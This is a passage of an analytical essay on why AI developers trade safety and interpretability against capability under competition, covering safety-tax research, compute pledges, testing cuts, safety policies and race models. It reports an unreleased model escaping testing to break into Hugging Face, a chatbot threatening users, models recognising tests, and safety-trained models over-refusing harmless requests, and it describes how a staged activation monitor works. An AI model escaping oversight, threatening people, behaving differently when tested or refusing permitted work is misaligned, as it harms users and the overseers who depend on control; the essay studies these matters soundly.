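Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, saw the same kind of loss when safety training adjusted every parameter. They then used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to them. In its smallest form, the correction to each table of weights is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

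The smallest correction made the models about as safe as full training did, and they kept most of their ability to reason. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at coding, while the 7-billion-parameter one improved across the tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test the models against deliberate attempts to trick them. Their method also did not work on a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to reason at length.

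*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate remedy. At each step of training, the program calculates one adjustment for safety and one for reasoning, then removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. For example, if raising one parameter would improve reasoning, but safety training would lower it by 1 and raise a second parameter by 2, the program drops the first change and keeps the second.

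A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its general ability score fell from 65.5 to 64.8. A 14-billion-parameter model improved on both. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on a test of general knowledge. The paper describes the loss of reasoning ability as effectively eliminated.

Users of the smaller model would still notice a loss of usefulness, because it refused 22.3% of harmless requests after safety training, up from 4.7% before. Sun and colleagues had added training to prevent such refusals, and without it the model refused 47.7%. A mathematics test doesn't detect this loss, because algebra problems rarely resemble dangerous requests.

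Other researchers have tried more remedies, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning, which *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions in its review. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a slight loss usually remained. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative.

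Reasoning models can also be safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 openly available models, and the three that best resisted attacks were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI. The paper attributes this to their ability to reflect before answering, though their developers' careful safety training could also explain it.

Within about 20 months, researchers had reduced a loss of 31 points to around one point on similar tests, though with different models. Supporters of the third premise can fairly cite this quick reduction, but the reason for it may not apply to transparency. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that LoRA works because refusing harmful requests takes only a small change to a few directions in a large network. Making a network readable means changing how it represents thousands or millions of concepts, so there may be no equally small correction.

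### Explanations as a selling point

The fourth premise is that buyers reward usefulness now. They might also pay for transparency, which would end the conflict even if the compute multiple never fell. Amodei gave two reasons to expect buyers to pay for it. Companies avoid AI in some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because they cannot be sure how it will behave. In other work, such as mortgage decisions, they cannot legally use AI whose decisions they cannot explain. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in such industries, and told competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability too.

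This was a plan rather than evidence of sales. A month earlier, Amodei had said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's early investment in interpretability had no commercial value. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company's focus on safety had helped it win business from large companies. Those customers may value careful testing or a good reputation, but nobody could fully interpret the models they were buying.

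Mortgages are also a weaker example than they look, because a lender's data usually fit in a table, where readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones. A bank that needs to explain its decisions could use one of those instead of a readable language model. The demand Amodei describes is strongest where the work involves free text and the buyer must give reasons, as with the insurance claims that Kenny and Shah studied.

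Regulation could create more of this demand. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* notes that the EU's AI Act requires explanations for high-risk systems, but adds that researchers largely cannot yet verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. If a regulator accepts any plausible explanation, a developer can cheaply attach one to an opaque model. Developers can charge more for transparency only when buyers or regulators can tell a faithful explanation from one that is merely convincing.

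### One model or a company's whole budget

A company has more options than the two in this argument, a readable model and an opaque one. It can sell an opaque model and pay for research into reading it, or build a smaller readable model to study.

Under the lag formula, these choices delay products by very different amounts. If a company gives 20% of its training computation to interpretability research, its products get 80% of the computation they could have had. This is equivalent to a compute multiple of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and delays the products by about five weeks at tenfold growth. Giving up 2% delays them by about three days. Making the product itself weight-sparse, with a compute multiple of 100, delays it by two years.

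The research requires spending on computing and on skilled people who could otherwise be improving products. Even so, a company that rejects a readable product as too expensive may still be able to afford much more work on transparency.

### The user or everyone else

Usefulness concerns a model's users, but safety often protects other people. A model that refuses to help with a crime is less useful to the person asking, by design. The company deploying a model and the people using it may also want different things. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

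Safety training can also make models less helpful to ordinary users, and it affects some more than others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, edited copies of four openly available models to remove their tendency to refuse. They asked the original and edited versions harmless questions that sounded sensitive, in English and five other languages, and had another model choose the more helpful answer. In most of the other languages, it picked the edited version's answer more often than it did in English. This happened even in Chinese, where safety training gave about as much protection as in English.

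Refusals explained most of the difference on the hardest questions. On the other two sets, the original models refused barely more often than the edited ones, but tended to give less complete and less practical answers. Users would have trouble noticing this because they never see the fuller answer. The choice of judge matters because a language model may rate answers higher for detail that a person would not need. Editing a model can also change more than its refusals.

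Transparency divides costs and benefits in a similar way. If reading a model reveals that it would help someone build a weapon, the discovery mainly benefits people who never use the model. Customers have little reason to pay for this kind of safety, so the fourth premise remains strong for it even if a bank pays well for explanations.

### Today or the life of the product

A readable model may be less useful at release but more valuable over several years, because its developer can find and repair faults sooner. Suppose a model earns $10 million a month until newer models replace it on a fixed date two years from now, and there is a 25% chance that a hidden fault will take it off the market for six months. The expected loss is $15 million. If a readable design let the developer catch four out of five such faults before release, the design would save $12 million on average.

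That saving would justify delaying the release by one month, which loses $10 million in sales and corresponds to a compute multiple of about 1.2. It would not justify the 3.6-month delay that a multiple of 2 requires, which would lose $36 million. These invented figures count only the developer's own losses. If the fault harms patients or borrowers before anyone notices it, preventing it is worth more than $12 million, but the developer may never have to pay for that additional harm.

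## How companies set priorities under competition

A developer that wants a more transparent model has to take resources from its other projects. Those resources are computing power, researchers, and the weeks between finishing a model and selling it, and competition makes all three more valuable.

### What a developer divides

OpenAI researchers must apply to senior executives for computing "credits" before starting a project, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026), a reprinted Financial Times report. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) describes a budget that the company reassesses every quarter, with requests for extra "flex" capacity in between. Under such a system, a team that wants to train a readable model competes for computing power every three months with a larger training run, work on cheaper answers and the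 next launch.

Suppose a company has 100 units of computation for its next model and considers giving 10 of them to a readable model for study. With the rough exponent of 0.05 used earlier, the main model's reducible loss would be about 0.5% higher, which few customers would notice. But executives can predict fairly well how much the 10 units would improve the main model, while nobody can predict what the company would learn from the readable model. Other teams will also want 10 units, and each can truthfully say that its request would make little difference to the main model.

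Time and compute are partly interchangeable. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a model released four weeks late competes with models trained with about 1.19 times as much. Four more weeks of testing therefore sets a developer back about as much as giving up 16% of its training compute. Researchers' time is harder to convert into compute, but people who can analyze a network's internal workings could often help train the next one too.

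### From one "code red" to another

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" in response. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, launched a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Some early users got threats and declarations of love from the Bing chatbot, and within two weeks Microsoft had limited each conversation to five questions.

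Releases then became more frequent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six releases for which the company had published safety findings. The first, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024, and four of the others came out in January and February 2025. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that companies wanted "the best model every quarter".

In December 2025, three years after Google's alarm, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude had become better at writing code. People close to OpenAI said that over several months executives had often refused computing power to researchers who did not work on language models, or had given them too little to test their ideas.

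Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". Both accounts could be true, since most of that research may concern language models. Chen gave no breakdown, and the critics spoke anonymously, so neither side has offered figures that an outsider could check.

### The pledge of 20%

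In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn cites a source who said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total at the end.

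The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that this was 100 units a year and that the company's total tripled every year. The table gives the team's share of all OpenAI's computing under each reading:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
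| 2 units for three years, then 14 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, alignment could soon have become a small part of its work. But half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the 2023 amount, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for flex capacity. According to Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, the team received around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. A small early share would fit the last reading in the table, but OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, long before any larger share was due.

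Leike had resigned a few days earlier and wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They favoured rigorous testing of the models it was building over theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI has since described the 20% as a commitment to AI safety, not to this one team. On that interpretation, outsiders would have to see the whole safety budget to know whether the company kept its word.

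Competition is only part of the explanation. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never went back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. Leike's remark about products is the most direct evidence that commercial pressure mattered, but a team that depends on one powerful supporter could lose its computing power even in a company with no rivals.

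### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough and that the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* puts the testing time at six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models.

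These articles all rest on one investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence. They also don't support an exact percentage for the reduction. A fall from six months to six days would be a cut of about 97%, but that compares an entirely new model with unnamed later ones, some of which may have been updates to models OpenAI had already tested. The eight people's accounts do make it credible that some evaluators had only days.

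OpenAI published its new framework four days after the report. The company said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its testing had to keep up. It had built automated tests for this and kept slower "deep dives" by experts as a check on them. This defence is reasonable, because a computer can run thousands of tests overnight and a small update may not need a six-month investigation.

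Reading a model's internals is much harder to speed up than scoring its answers. Even in OpenAI's small weight-sparse models, working out one simple circuit by hand took about a day. In a week of testing, a team can run automated detectors on a new model's activations, but it has no time to discover how an unfamiliar behaviour works. Shorter testing therefore affects transparency more than it affects answer-scoring tests.

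### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Leading developers have written policies that set out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains an exception. If another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote. The exception has four conditions:

- OpenAI must first confirm that "the risk landscape has actually changed".
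- It must announce the adjustment publicly.
- It must judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The reasoning behind the exception is that withholding a dangerous ability protects people less once someone else sells it without safeguards. This reasoning is strongest for misuse, since a criminal can go to the careless company instead. It is weaker for a model with hidden aims, because a second such model adds a second danger whatever the first one does. The conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on whether the company has met them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework.

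Anthropic went further in February 2026 and changed what its policy promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 version required the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

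Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it gave other reasons too, saying that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and that governments had acted slowly. Some of the safeguards it had planned might be impossible for any company alone. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

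The policy now includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
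| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but "we will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment in this scenario" |

The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's own researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Neither covers a rival that is close behind and careless, which is the situation people usually mean by a race. For cases outside the table, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing", which is much weaker than the original promise.

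Anthropic's best argument is that a firm promise to stop, whatever others do, could give the lead to whoever cares least about safety. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the stronger promise because of a problem it only expected. Rivals that read the new policy have less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic. Both companies cite competition in their policies as a reason for a weaker commitment, which is more direct evidence of rivals' influence on safety policy than anonymous complaints are.

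### Safeguards that companies paid for

Competition has not stopped developers from adopting expensive safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections, including programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It did so before its competitors had to, and later wrote that the safeguards had come "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Some other companies then built similar filters.

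OpenAI adopted a more expensive measure in 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's activations at every token it writes.
2. If a detector finds something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
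3. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff. Unless the staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation of the work it covers, so a model running on 100 GPUs needs about 20 more for monitoring. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is slightly too high even for the monitored work, since 20 of 120 GPUs is one sixth. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, points out that the 20% does not apply to all of OpenAI's internal use of models, though he still calls it "a substantial compute tax".

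The detectors are a form of after-the-fact interpretability, because they read an opaque model's internal numbers. They do not explain how the model reached its decision, and they can miss a pattern that nobody trained them to recognize. But OpenAI has in effect accepted a compute multiple of about 1.2 on its most sensitive work, less than a year after declaring a "code red". A leading developer can evidently accept a multiple of this size for transparency, at least when it has a pressing reason. The multiple for OpenAI's weight-sparse models is far higher, at 100 to 1,000.

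OpenAI started making such sacrifices only after the accident, however. According to its chief scientist, Pachocki, whose account Constantin relays, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. A mistaken forecast is different from a decision to cut costs, though a company in less of a hurry might have monitored more models as a precaution. OpenAI later classed its model Astra as having critical hacking ability, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards this required for its release.

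Interpretability research has also survived the competition, and companies use it in release decisions. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers looked for internal signs that the model recognized tests, then suppressed those signs to see whether it behaved worse. Under its policy, Anthropic now plans regular assessments of its models' behaviour, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", the study of the mechanisms inside a trained network. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one of four outside assessors who examine its models and monitoring systems from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the terms.

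In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman told Heath that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring. He gave no amount, so the statement is no easier to check than the 2023 pledge.

Companies also compete for researchers, and this can favour safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, the head of a safety nonprofit, who argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not slowed some of its training that August. The heads of its safety systems and ethics work had already left. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September over what he considered a race between the two companies. A company that needs these researchers has a commercial reason to be careful. But researchers who resign can no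 longer argue for safety at budget meetings, and the Superalignment team's experience after Sutskever stopped working suggests that losing such advocates matters.

### How investment raises the price of delay

Companies have much more money at stake in AI than they did in 2022. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars. Mills argues that they will have to outpace competitors to profit from the investment.

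Delaying a new model is expensive because the developer has to keep paying for its data centres in the meantime. Suppose a developer has $100 billion of data centres whose equipment loses its value evenly over five years, and investors expect a return of 10% a year. The data centres then have to earn about $30 billion a year, or $2.5 billion a month, to break even, whether or not the developer has a new model to sell. A developer that rents its computers under a long contract faces the same problem.

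When a company delays a model, though, it can use the computers for other models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for August 2026, when the company restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. In the following week, across the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra fell by 59.2% and the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that Astra had been using about a quarter of the GPUs and that total use fell by only about 2%.

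Researchers had found other uses for the machines within a week. A company therefore loses less by holding back one model than the calculation above suggests, since most of the equipment keeps doing useful work. It mainly loses the sales and progress that the delayed model would have brought. Executives could also give the freed GPUs to a transparency project without buying more. OpenAI did prioritize safety and alignment work when it moved projects to the secure systems, but it has not said how much of the freed computation that work received.

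Investors may also be more patient than Mills assumes. Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher who now invests in AI companies, told the Financial Times that whether OpenAI has the best model is "the wrong question". ChatGPT had about 800 million users at the time, and Xiao thought their habits protected the company better than its research did. If so, OpenAI could fall a few months behind without losing most of its customers. Altman's "code red" suggests he was less confident of this.

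A stock market listing could make it harder for a company to slow down. Heath expected that investors would have reacted strongly to OpenAI's slowdown if the company had been publicly traded. A fall in the share price would reduce the value of employees' shares and make it more expensive to raise money for the next data centre, though it would not take money from the company directly. Shareholders might also punish a company that released a model and then had to withdraw it, so their reaction to a delay would depend on how likely they thought an accident was.

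### Why opaque designs persist

An executive who sincerely wanted transparent models could still approve another dense, opaque network every time, partly because of hardware. The chips in AI data centres reach full speed only on dense blocks of numbers. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the phrase "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is the best idea. Dense networks suit the available chips very well. Developers then buy more of those chips, and chip makers design the next generation to suit these customers.

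Companies have also written their software for dense networks, including the programs that split training across thousands of GPUs and those that serve answers to millions of people. Their experience is just as specialized. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models because it had trained many similar networks. Nobody has comparable experience with a readable design at that scale, so the first large training run would be risky as well as expensive.

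Money already spent should not affect a company's next decision, but what that money bought makes another opaque model cheaper. Suppose that an opaque model costs $100 million to train and a readable equivalent costs $120 million, plus a one-time $80 million for new software and failed attempts. The first readable model would cost $200 million, twice as much as the opaque one, but the average over ten models would fall to $128 million. A company that planned ten models ahead might think this worthwhile, but one that needs the best model next quarter will not accept the cost of the first.

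Focusing on a few methods strengthens this effect. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI oriented its research around "a small number of very scalable directions" because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. Such a focus can limit work on other ideas, as Jerry Tworek's departure shows. Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted more computing power and staff to study models that keep learning after their initial training. According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki disagreed with his approach and considered the existing language-model architecture more promising. Tworek left in January 2026.

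Pachocki may well have been right, and nothing in the account suggests bad faith. But a proposal for a readable architecture would face the same objection and be harder to defend, because its supporters concede from the start that the model will be less capable for its cost. They would have to persuade executives to judge it by a different standard.

The usual standards do not include transparency. Steerling, for example, scored below most of the opaque models that Guide Labs compared it with, and a buyer who sees only those scores would not learn that it is more transparent. Developers' training methods have a similar bias. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, and how well people understand a model is very hard to quantify.

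OpenAI's monitorability score is a partial exception, since other developers can publish results on the same tests for buyers to compare. But it measures what a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning and actions. A comparable score for the network's internals would need to distinguish a model people can understand from one that only looks understandable, and researchers have not agreed on how to do that.

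## Does competition leave developers a choice?

People who defend fast, opaque development often say that competition makes it necessary. They could mean any of three things:

- No alternative exists.
- An alternative exists, but it would ruin any company that took it alone.
- No group of companies or governments could arrange for everyone to take it.

Steerling and OpenAI's expensive monitoring show that alternatives exist. People often confuse the other two claims. A shop that closes on Sundays may lose its customers to one that stays open, but if a law closes both, neither loses customers to the other. Closing alone can ruin a shop even though a group could arrange for everyone to close.

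### What a company loses by falling behind

How much a company would lose by acting alone depends on how far behind it falls. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes companies competing for a prize, commercial leadership, which is more likely to go to whoever reaches very advanced AI first. In the main version, each month of delay lowers a company's odds against each rival by about 7%. With three otherwise equal companies, one that arrives m months after the other two wins with probability

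1 / (1 + 2 × e^(0.075m))

The table combines this with the lags calculated earlier, assuming that effective compute grows tenfold a year:

| Compute multiple of the readable model | Lag | Chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 33% |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 32% |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 28% |
| 10 | 12 months | 17% |
| 100 | 24 months | 8% |

Gan chose the figure of 0.075, rather than measuring it, so that the model would reproduce an assumed level of racing. If arriving first mattered twice as much, a lag of one year would lower the chance to about 8%. Even then, a one-month lag would lower it by only about three percentage points, so a company can't claim that every kind of transparency would ruin it. The claim of ruin is much more credible for a weight-sparse product with a compute multiple of 100.

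A company could also lose the prize without going bankrupt. In the main version of Gan's model, the prize is worth three times what each company keeps whether it wins or not. A two-year lag would lower a company's expected value by about 39%, ignoring the lower value of later income. But Gan leaves out sales during the race, and a company with large debts might not survive two years of weak sales.

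### Two games

Suppose that developers A and B each choose whether to be careful, perhaps by building a slower but readable model, or to race. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and each get 1, when they could each have had 3 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to be careful doesn't help, because each developer gains by breaking it.

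A government could still change the outcome by imposing a fine of 2 for racing. This would lower the payoff of 4 to 2 and the payoff of 1 to −1, so being careful would be the better choice whatever the other developer did. Without the fine, being careful alone is the worst option, but a group can change that.

Now suppose that racing against a careful rival pays less than being careful together:

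| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will be careful. Being careful gives A an average of 4p, and racing gives 3p + (1 − p). Being careful is better when

4p > 3p + 1 − p, or p > 1/2

If a developer is 60% confident that the other will be careful, being careful has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing has one of 2.2. At 40% confidence, the payoffs are 1.6 for being careful and 1.8 for racing. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be. Fines aren't necessary, but each developer needs good evidence that the other will be careful. Without it, both may keep racing although neither wants to.

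Some remarks by executives seem to fit the assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his rivals were certain to stop too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

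These answers do not show which game the companies are in, because both developers also prefer joint care to joint racing in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are 3 and 1. It would be more revealing to ask Hassabis whether he would keep his own company paused if the others had stopped and he could secretly continue. Amodei's concern about enforcement suggests that he expects somebody would be tempted to continue.

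### What turns one game into the other

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows how the risk of an accident can change the game. Two sides choose whether to build an extremely powerful AI. Winning is worth W, losing to the other side costs the same amount, and a catastrophe costs both sides D. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds alone expects

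(1 − q) × W − q × D

This is negative when q exceeds W / (W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and an assurance game above it.

The same payoffs give the confidence that each side needs in the other's restraint. If both have an equal chance of winning a race, holding back is better when p is greater than (1 − q)W / (qD):

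| Risk of catastrophe | Confidence needed if D is 9 times W | Confidence needed if D is 4.5 times W |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none is enough | none is enough |
| 15% | 63% | none is enough |
| 20% | 44% | 89% |
| 30% | 26% | 52% |
| 50% | 11% | 22% |

In the last column, the prize is twice as large. A bigger prize or a smaller risk makes racing more attractive and can turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Disagreements about racing are therefore often disagreements about q. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 30% can accept the same logic and recommend opposite policies.

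The essay points out that the harm from losing does not affect the 10% threshold, but it does affect how much confidence a side needs. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20% risk rises from 44% to about 62%. People who fear defeat by a rival may therefore be in an assurance game and still have good reason to race.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, gives an example in which holding back makes sense only if a side is very confident that the other will too. Each side loses 1 point by building. A lone builder that survives takes 10 points from the other side. Any building carries a 50% risk of destroying everything, which loses each side 10 points. Building alone therefore loses 1 point on average, while joint restraint loses nothing. But if the other side builds, building loses 6 points on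 average and holding back loses 10. Holding back is better only when a side is more than 80% confident that the other will do the same. The threshold is this high despite the 50% risk because, in this example, a catastrophe is no worse for a side than losing to its rival.

Real developers can also change their choice over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, the companies race. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can last. At high risk, the companies can still pace themselves but won't race permanently, even if no government intervenes.

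Suppose profits grow 10% a year when both companies advance at full speed, and safety knowledge advances at 40% of that speed. If both companies slowed to match it, their profits would grow 4% a year. Racing adds another 6 percentage points, so if the risk of disaster while racing is constant, pacing together is worth more to them once that risk exceeds 6% a year. This calculation counts only lost profits, so companies that also cared about harm to other people would accept pacing at a lower risk.

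Trust and verification then determine whether the companies reach the better outcome. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and each company may suspect that its rival will never stop. If a company takes a long time to notice that its rival has stopped, racing forever can become self-sustaining, because whichever company stops first lets the other race unopposed for a long time. With very little trust, both companies race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever.

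Faster detection can also backfire when trust between developers is intermediate. Each developer loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, so both may wait. Stopping immediately makes sense again only once detection is fast enough. Verification also has to cover unreleased models. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their strongest models until release, because a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

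### What happens with more competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest mathematical models of an AI race. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Each team also has a level of enmity e, which ranges from 0 (it doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

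Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is xse/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of x, so the expected loss is x/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

s = μ / (en), and so risk of disaster = 1 − μ / (en)

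If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. With μ equal to 1, the results are:

| Teams | Risk with enmity 1 | Risk with enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

The race becomes more dangerous as more teams join. It becomes safer when teams are friendlier to each other, and also when μ is larger, because skill then matters more and teams gain less by cutting corners.

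Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ equal to 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's skill, 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if everyone knows everyone's. Fudenberg and Koh seem to find the opposite, that hidden progress makes pacing harder, but teams in the older model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another. A close contest therefore makes the leader cut safety, and nobody can reward restraint. Developers release new models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that they can respond to one another is closer to their situation, but only if they can tell what their rivals are doing.

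*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn from the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, models companies trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides its limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

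They also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the companies below a critical market size and a negative one above it, where the companies race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account by Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

An example with invented numbers makes this less puzzling. Suppose that success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, that a catastrophe is worth −10 to every company, and that the risk of catastrophe is 60%. Even a company that was sure to win the race would expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. A company that stays out while others race expects −6. If it joins two equal rivals without changing the risk, it has a one-in-three chance of winning and expects about −4.7. Joining is therefore better than staying out while others race,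 although every company would prefer that nobody built AGI.

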